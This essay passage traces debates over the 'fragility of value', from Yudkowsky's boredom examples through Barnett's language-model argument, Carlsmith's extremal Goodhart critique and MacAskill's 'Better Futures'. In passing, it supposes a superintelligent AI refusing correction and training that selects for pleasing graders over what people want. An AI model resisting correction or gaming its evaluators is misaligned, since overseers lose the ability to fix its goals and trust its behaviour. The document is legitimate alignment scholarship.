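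A commenter on that post observed that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. Similarly, a mind that did not value novelty might still produce plenty of it as a side effect. Yudkowsky thinks we cannot count on this. In his view, valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them, and a wonderful future will not appear by itself any more than paperclips will.

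### What the claim owes to fun theory

Yudkowsky says the fun theory posts contain some of the "hidden details" behind short phrases such as "learning, discovering, freely choosing". But he says that his thesis relies on more of his Overcoming Bias writing than any other statement does, and that a full defence would take readers back through about 75 per cent of his posts. He mostly assumes that they have read the arguments and gives them the conclusion.

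The most important earlier posts are from November 2007. In "Thou Art Godshatter", Yudkowsky described human desires as fragments of evolution's single criterion, reproductive success. Natural selection made humans want many different things that used to lead to reproduction, and people now want those things for their own sake. His example in "In Praise of Boredom" is that sex is fun even with birth control. "Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers", from the same month, explains why people keep a desire after it stops serving reproduction. On this account, boredom is a product of human evolution, and a mind with a different origin need not have it.

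Yudkowsky draws on later posts to explain why a superintelligence would not notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. By 2008 he had concluded that no standard outside all minds could show the function to be wrong. A paperclip maximizer would judge any proposed change by how many paperclips it led to, so it would have no reason to start caring about novelty. The loss would also be permanent, because nothing left would want the missing value back.

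This argument does not depend on his writing about fun, but his best developed example, boredom, comes from fun theory. Most people can easily accept that a machine might not share our sense of humour, but boredom looks like something every intelligent mind would need. If boredom turns out to be peculiar to humans, other values that seem universal may be too.

### The first objections

Hanson, who shared the blog with Yudkowsky, asked in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom* whether the post described "the Eliezer concept of boring" rather than the human one. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and do not expect to learn from it.

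One commenter replied that these lives look repetitive only from a distance, since such people don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema. Another added that players enjoy video games largely because their brains are learning, even if they wouldn't call it learning. These replies show that most people want some variety, and hardly anyone would choose to repeat one day forever, which is all the argument for fragility requires. But Hanson may still be right that most people want much less novelty than Yudkowsky does. Someone else in the thread pointed out that interest in old pleasures recovers, so eating strawberries every six months might never become dull. If so, many people could be content with a large but limited stock of pleasures, without needing an endless supply of new insights.

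Hanson also rejected the conclusion of *Value is Fragile*, writing that he had read and considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been "terribly lucky" to produce humanlike values, or whether good values would be unlikely only in the stage after ours. Yudkowsky replied that the path evolution took looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them. This explains the apparent good fortune without luck, but it also means that a later civilization with different values could think its own origins just as fortunate. Yudkowsky can accept that, since he thinks people have to judge the future by the values they have.

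Other readers doubted that "human morals" refers to a single set of values. One feared that a future built from a weighted sum of everyone's morality could still be horrifying, though better than a galaxy of paperclips. Someone predicted in reply that the horror would soon wear off.

The most direct challenge to the boredom example was that any capable agent would acquire boredom because it is useful. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, listed boredom among the values likely in any creature with roughly human-level brain power. He reasoned that a creature that kept doing the same thing would probably be stuck with a second-best solution. He later replied to his own comment, saying he had missed the main point, because it doesn't matter how many values survive if a single critical one is lost.

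Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, took the objection further by calling boredom "a universal instrumental value", one that almost any agent would adopt because it helps with almost any goal. He argued that the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because Yudkowsky has imagined a search with nothing left to find. He is right, and the same is true of the agent that settles on an activity that yields 12. Both would keep exploring for a very long time in a world that kept offering better options.

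However, the boredom in Tyler's own example from 2011 is far from human boredom. He wrote that a gold-mining machine would get bored with unprofitable research but never with digging holes. A world full of such machines might have excellent mining methods and still be as monotonous as Yudkowsky feared. In a comment that appears to be his, Yudkowsky rated the chance that an evolved alien species would share the human kind of boredom as medium, and the chance that a paperclip maximizer would as low. Another commenter complained that he gave no arguments for these ratings.

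Competition might keep the future varied even if no single mind valued variety. One commenter agreed that relentlessly pursuing a badly chosen goal would probably lead to a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if one agent gained an overwhelming advantage over all others. Yudkowsky had considered the idea that minds without boredom would "fail to thrive" and die out. In answer, he explained how humans came to want novelty for its own sake, but he did not show what competition would favour. Rivals who kept surprising one another would have to keep learning, but they would learn whatever helped them win, which might not include the kinds of novelty that people enjoy.

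## How the fragility argument was restated and disputed, 2011 to 2026

Yudkowsky wrote *Value is Fragile* for blog readers who already knew most of his work. In 2011 he took the argument to a research conference on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, with the paper *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. The paper opens with two common reactions to the problem of building a self-improving AI that turns out well. Some people propose a simple design they think will work. Others reply that "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. He thought the problem was solvable, though not simply, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them through reflection.

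In a longer version of the paper, he answers the second group with an argument that still draws on boredom. Researchers who want future minds to develop freely, he says, are expressing a human preference that few other possible minds would share. Most random utility functions lead to "sterile, boring futures" because the resulting agents don't care about novelty and diversity. This improves on the three imagined minds of 2009 in one respect, since it appeals to something his opponents already want. But no developer would choose a utility function at random, so the argument has little bearing on a machine that people have tried, imperfectly, to give human values.

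### Nine digits out of ten

Other writers at Yudkowsky's institute used the image of endless repetition to make a point about pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce, throughout the universe, whatever moral principles it receives. If told that only pleasure matters, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one supremely pleasant experience in a loop. If told to minimize suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. These cases support the complexity of value, because each principle leaves out something that people want. They are weaker evidence of fragility, which concerns nearly complete sets of values, because each principle contains only one value.

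Yudkowsky returned to the subject of boredom in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which summarises the views behind the institute's strategy and includes complexity and fragility among its five theses. He argues that a goal system that is 90 per cent right does not produce 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not reach somebody 90 per cent similar to him. His example is an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much lower setting for "boredom". It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours.

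The corresponding mind in 2009 had no boredom at all. A lower setting is closer to the partial errors that the earlier cases did not cover, although Yudkowsky doesn't explain how low it would have to be before the aliens stopped looking for new experiences. The telephone comparison is stronger than his argument needs. One wrong digit always ruins a phone number, whereas he had accepted in 2009 that some losses would leave much of the value intact. He also compares a friendly AI to a threshold that a design has to pass, which leaves room for some mistakes.

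One forum commenter replied that losing a number from a phone book leaves the rest of the book usable, and that people's interests are similar, since someone can stop enjoying fishing and remain almost the same person. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* questioned how the number gets dialled. Someone who hears twelve digits once and writes them down from memory will probably make a mistake, but someone who writes each digit as it comes and can ask for corrections probably won't. The commenter argued that training an AI resembles the second method, and that values only look fragile because MIRI wanted to install them all at once. This is a good reply as long as somebody notices the errors and can still fix them, but Yudkowsky was concerned about a machine powerful enough to refuse the correction.

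Another reader thought millions of years of one peak experience sounded rather good, provided the AI first removed their capacity for boredom. They considered this a catastrophe only in the sense that something better had been possible. They also expected a good outcome if their best friend, whose values differed slightly from their own, became superintelligent.

The claim that every capable agent needs boredom also came back. A commenter pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, patterns that mix many short moves with occasional long ones. On this view, boredom approximates the best way of searching, and a superintelligence would have a better version of it. Yudkowsky's later entry *Complexity of value* gives a general answer to such objections. Free people are often happier, but an agent that maximizes happiness would compare freedom with every other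 means of producing happiness, and a large number of brains set to maximum happiness would produce more. The same reply applies to novelty that an agent seeks only as a means to another goal.

### The mother in the burning building

Later disputes relied less on boredom than on a parable from 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device can also make outcomes more or less likely. If it resets time after 99 per cent of coin flips that land heads and 1 per cent of those that land tails, the user will see tails 99 times in 100.

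The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix still allows other disastrous outcomes, because the user cares about her health, her state of mind and countless other things that the instruction leaves out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish "smaller than an entire human morality" is safe, and that a safe genie would have to share all the user's standards of judgment.

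### Whether language models made the problem easier

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had solved much of one part of this problem. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett 2023) describes two ways somebody can fail to do what you want. Your instructions may not capture what you meant, or they may not want to follow them. Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky and two MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, the view that both would be hard to prevent in AI. Yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. He thought people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. That would supply a "human value function", though it wouldn't make any AI care about it.

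Yudkowsky answered in the comments that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to get an AI to form accurate beliefs, but hard in theory to shape its preferences. The complexity of value matters for the preferences because the more information developers have to get into them, the harder and more dangerous an already unreliable process becomes. Barnett replied that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of expecting superintelligences to misunderstand people. He had said so explicitly in his post.

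A 2017 MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives each of them some support. It warns that a system able to work out its operators' goals would still need a reason to pursue them, so MIRI was distinguishing knowledge from motivation years before GPT-4. But the agenda also says that it is practically impossible to state human intentions fully in machine-readable form, and proposes that machines learn them instead. Language models have gone a long way towards learning them, and Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such a command of language so early.

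In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 post, complaining that people were using it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding human values. He wrote that the post was about the algorithmic complexity of those values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce our judgments. That complexity matters for the goals an AI must have, but it doesn't imply anything about what the AI can predict.

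The original post mostly supports him. The Pump understands nothing, and greater "genie intelligence" appears only as a source of plans that no human would think of. He is less convincing when he insists that the example is not about AI, because the post draws lessons about genies of every level of intelligence. A later reviewer of Barnett's post found that denial implausible. The note also doesn't address the difficulty that the Pump pursues exactly the function its user enters. Nothing is wrong with its motivation, and the whole disaster comes from the user's failure to specify what to pursue, which is the problem Barnett thinks language models have eased.

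How much language models have eased the problem depends on how people use them. A commenter summarized Barnett's position as saying that human values now have a very short description, "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic objected that calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers is an equally short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could form part of the AI's own reasoning.

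Another commenter proposed measuring a goal's complexity given everything the AI already knows. Suppose a model contains a million concepts, one of which is roughly "what people would want". Picking it out takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million, while defining it from scratch might take millions of bits. That is progress, but training still has to select that concept rather than a similar one, such as "what the people grading me will approve", which may fit the same training examples equally well.

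One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without having them. Another, VojtaKovarik, accepted that current models do care about our preferences, but said the hard part was making powerful systems care about them robustly. Such systems must generalize correctly and not break down when they pursue their goals much harder. The Pump shows why that last condition matters. If someone connected it to GPT-4's judgments, it would look for whatever outcome scored highest, including any monstrous outcome that GPT-4 misjudged. A judge as good as an average person could be adequate for ordinary requests and still fail under that kind of search.

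Barnett restated his case a year later in terms of behaviour. He wrote that many people in AI safety around 2015 had imagined a general AI rigidly pursuing a subtly flawed goal, but that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. He is right, and the older picture of a machine that takes every sentence literally no longer describes the systems people use. But his observation doesn't establish what those systems would do with far more power.

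### From a good future to a survivable one

By then, Yudkowsky's practical argument depended less on getting values exactly right. In a 2022 post that Barnett quotes, he explains that by calling alignment lethally difficult he means that present techniques will not even produce an AI that refrains from killing everyone, not that an AI must have exact human values. In 2009 he had applied a more demanding standard than survival, citing the fragility of value as a reason to doubt that a future without human values would be worth much.

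Yudkowsky and Soares kept this emphasis in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AIs through training and cannot choose what the AIs will end up wanting. In one comparison, they note that evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented artificial sweeteners, which provide the sweetness without the energy. This comparison derives from the 2007 account of human desires as leftovers of natural selection, but they use it to predict that AIs will acquire strange goals. Their conclusion that humans would not survive such AIs does not depend on a theory of fun.

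### Slightly wrong values, pursued to the extreme

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the original claim in his January 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He thinks readers of Yudkowsky easily draw the broad lesson that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong utility function tends to produce a worthless or horrible future. The 2009 cases do not establish this. Citing the researcher Katja Grace, he notes that losing boredom, contact with reality or consciousness is a very specific way of being slightly wrong.

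Carlsmith says the nearest thing to a formal argument he has found is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Within a familiar range of options, the right utility function and a slightly wrong one may rank options similarly. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where the correlation between the two rankings can break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong function may then be no better, by the right one, than an option drawn at random, and a random arrangement of matter is dull. He calls this argument imprecise and says someone would have to explain when and why the correlation fails.

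Extreme optimization magnifies an omission, but it can't magnify an error that stays small across every possible outcome. *On the fragility of values* uses a toy model that defines the value of a world as the lowest of a hundred scores, for things like friendship and autonomy. If programmers forget autonomy, the AI may leave it at zero, and the world is then worth nothing. If they instead include everything but add an error that never exceeds one unit, and the best possible world is worth 1,000, the AI will choose one worth at least 999, however powerful it is.

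Carlsmith's most uncomfortable point is that the general argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would happily accept a future that repeats optimal experiences, or one inside experience machines. If they would still endorse those views after careful reflection, by Yudkowsky's reasoning they are paperclip maximizers relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure might disagree about which state was best.

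One reply is that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, because they have similar bodies, genes and brain structures, unlike an AI. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and adds that human selfishness makes it harder to believe. He still thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, and doesn't conclude that everyone should distrust everyone else.

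If that is right, value can survive some differences between minds, and finding out how large a difference it can survive would require evidence about particular minds. An AI trained on human writing might fall inside the tolerable range or well outside it, and we cannot determine which from extremal Goodhart alone.

### A narrow target even for humans

The philosopher William MacAskill also doubts that human control is enough, for reasons that have little to do with boredom. In *Better Futures*, a series from the research organization Forethought, MacAskill (2025) asks how good the future would be if humanity avoided extinction and a takeover by AI. He thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but expects the resulting future to be less than 10 per cent as good as it could be. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, eliminating the risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or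 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Perfecting the futures in which we survive would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much.

In the second essay of the series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is a narrow target. They call such a future a "eutopia", a word Yudkowsky had used for any future that is actually good to live in. Their much stricter definition requires at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

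Part of their case treats value as a product of factors, and Yudkowsky's claim depends on the same structure. His examples each involve one catastrophic omission, but in this model several ordinary shortcomings are enough to lose most of the value.

MacAskill also means something different by the loss. Yudkowsky's aliens, who replay one experience, have a future with almost no worth. MacAskill measures the distance from the best possible future, so a future could be wonderful by present standards, free of today's most obvious flaws and full of everything people now want, and still score badly. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral facts, whereas Yudkowsky assumes that values have no source outside the minds that hold them.

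MacAskill is also much more reluctant than Yudkowsky to describe an ideal future. Yudkowsky had set out thirty-one laws for a life worth living, but MacAskill thinks we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a serious mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future. He suggests it would have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and thoughtful decisions.

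Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people may well hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that future people will aim accurately enough, even with human values to guide them, and they look to trade and compromise between people with different moral views as another way to reach the target.
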